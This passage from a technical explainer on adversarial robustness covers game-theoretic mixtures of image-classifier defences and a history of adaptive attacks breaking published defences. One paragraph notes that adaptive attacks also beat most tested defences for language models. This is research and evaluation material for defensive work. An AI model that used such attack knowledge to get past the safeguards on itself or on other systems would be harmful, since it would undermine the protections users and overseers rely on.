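$$\max_{q,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d q_d A_{d,a} \ge v \;\text{ for every attack } a, \qquad \sum_d q_d = 1, \quad q_d \ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Its dual gives the attacker's best odds and has the same value, so within the table the order of play doesn't matter.

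The answer depends on which attacks are in the table. Two of the seven defences illustrate this. One applies random transformations to each image, and the other alters each image by attacking one network, then classifies the result with a second network. The entries are accuracies from Rathbun and colleagues' full table.

| Attack tailored to | Random transformations | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
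| Random transformations | 17% | 85% |
| Two networks | 66% | 12% |
| Both | 29% | 24% |

If the attacker has only the first two attacks, the defender does best by using the random transformations about 60% of the time. This guarantees an accuracy of about 44%, while neither defence alone guarantees more than 17%. The attack on both defences lowers the accuracy of that mixture to 27%, and the defender can't guarantee more than about 28% by changing the odds.

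The full CIFAR-10 table has 49 attacks, of which seven target one defence each and 42 target a pair. The best single defence, an adversarially trained ResNet, was 45% accurate under its worst attack. The best mixture reached 56.4%, and choosing among all seven defences with equal odds gave 51.6%. The best mixture used a spiking neural network, which computes with discrete pulses, 27% of the time, even though one attack reduced that network's accuracy to zero. The attacks that broke it did much less damage to most of the other defences.

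Letting several defences vote raised the accuracy to about 63%. Allowing the defence to also reject suspicious images raised it to 82.3%, counting every rejected attack as a success for the defence. With rejection, however, accuracy on unaltered images was only about 83%, compared with up to 96% for voting alone.

Adding an attack to the table can only lower the guaranteed accuracy, and adding a defence can only raise it. The table's value is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the best possible mixture could achieve. For the table's best mixture, it is an estimated upper bound on robust accuracy. That mixture uses five defences, but no attack in the table targets more than two at once. Rathbun and colleagues report that their attack method works poorly against three or more. This may be due more to the method than to the defences, since ARC found shared weaknesses that earlier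 attacks on mixtures had missed.

The entries are also averages over images, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve by choosing a different attack for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a mixture on every image in a different half of the test set. The table would list an accuracy of 50% for both, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image reduces it to zero. Rathbun and colleagues' attacker knows the defences well enough to do this. PubDef's score also comes from one attack applied to all the images, but that is more reasonable because an attacker who can't see the target doesn't know which attack will work on which image.

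Such a table is still useful for choosing between defences a team already has, and for finding which attacks do the most damage to a combination of them. The recommended mixture then needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed against it.

### The record of adaptive attacks

According to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, later analysis had shown by 2025 that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples were ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the main studies. Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker could evade ten methods for detecting altered images. With Anish Athalye, they then examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. The networks still misclassified some points within the budget, but their gradients no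 longer led the attack to those points. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences and broke all of them with adaptive attacks.

Transferred attacks can help reveal obfuscated gradients. If a transferred attack fools a network more often than a gradient attack on the network's own weights does, the gradient attack must be missing errors. *Auto-ART*, a system for automated robustness testing, compares white-box and black-box results as one of its preliminary checks. Passing such a check does not prove that the gradient attack is strong, because both attacks may be weak.

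Newer defences have failed in similar ways. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, had high accuracy under AutoAttack. The changes needed to fool it also looked meaningful to people, which suggested that its gradients were sound. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the gradients were not sound and that the defence was less robust than its first evaluation had indicated. The dummy-class defence lost about half its measured accuracy in 2026. Boosted adversarial training and most of the defences that compute after seeing the input also did much worse under attacks designed for them.

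The pattern extends to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences that lack proofs, but *Laundering AI Authority* notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not protect against kinds of change left out of training. Certified defences, such as randomized smoothing, come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which no attack can provide, so a certificate and an adaptive attack together confine the true value to a range. The range can be wide, because the proofs typically cover only changes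 so small that larger ones would still go unnoticed. The proofs also take a lot of computation.
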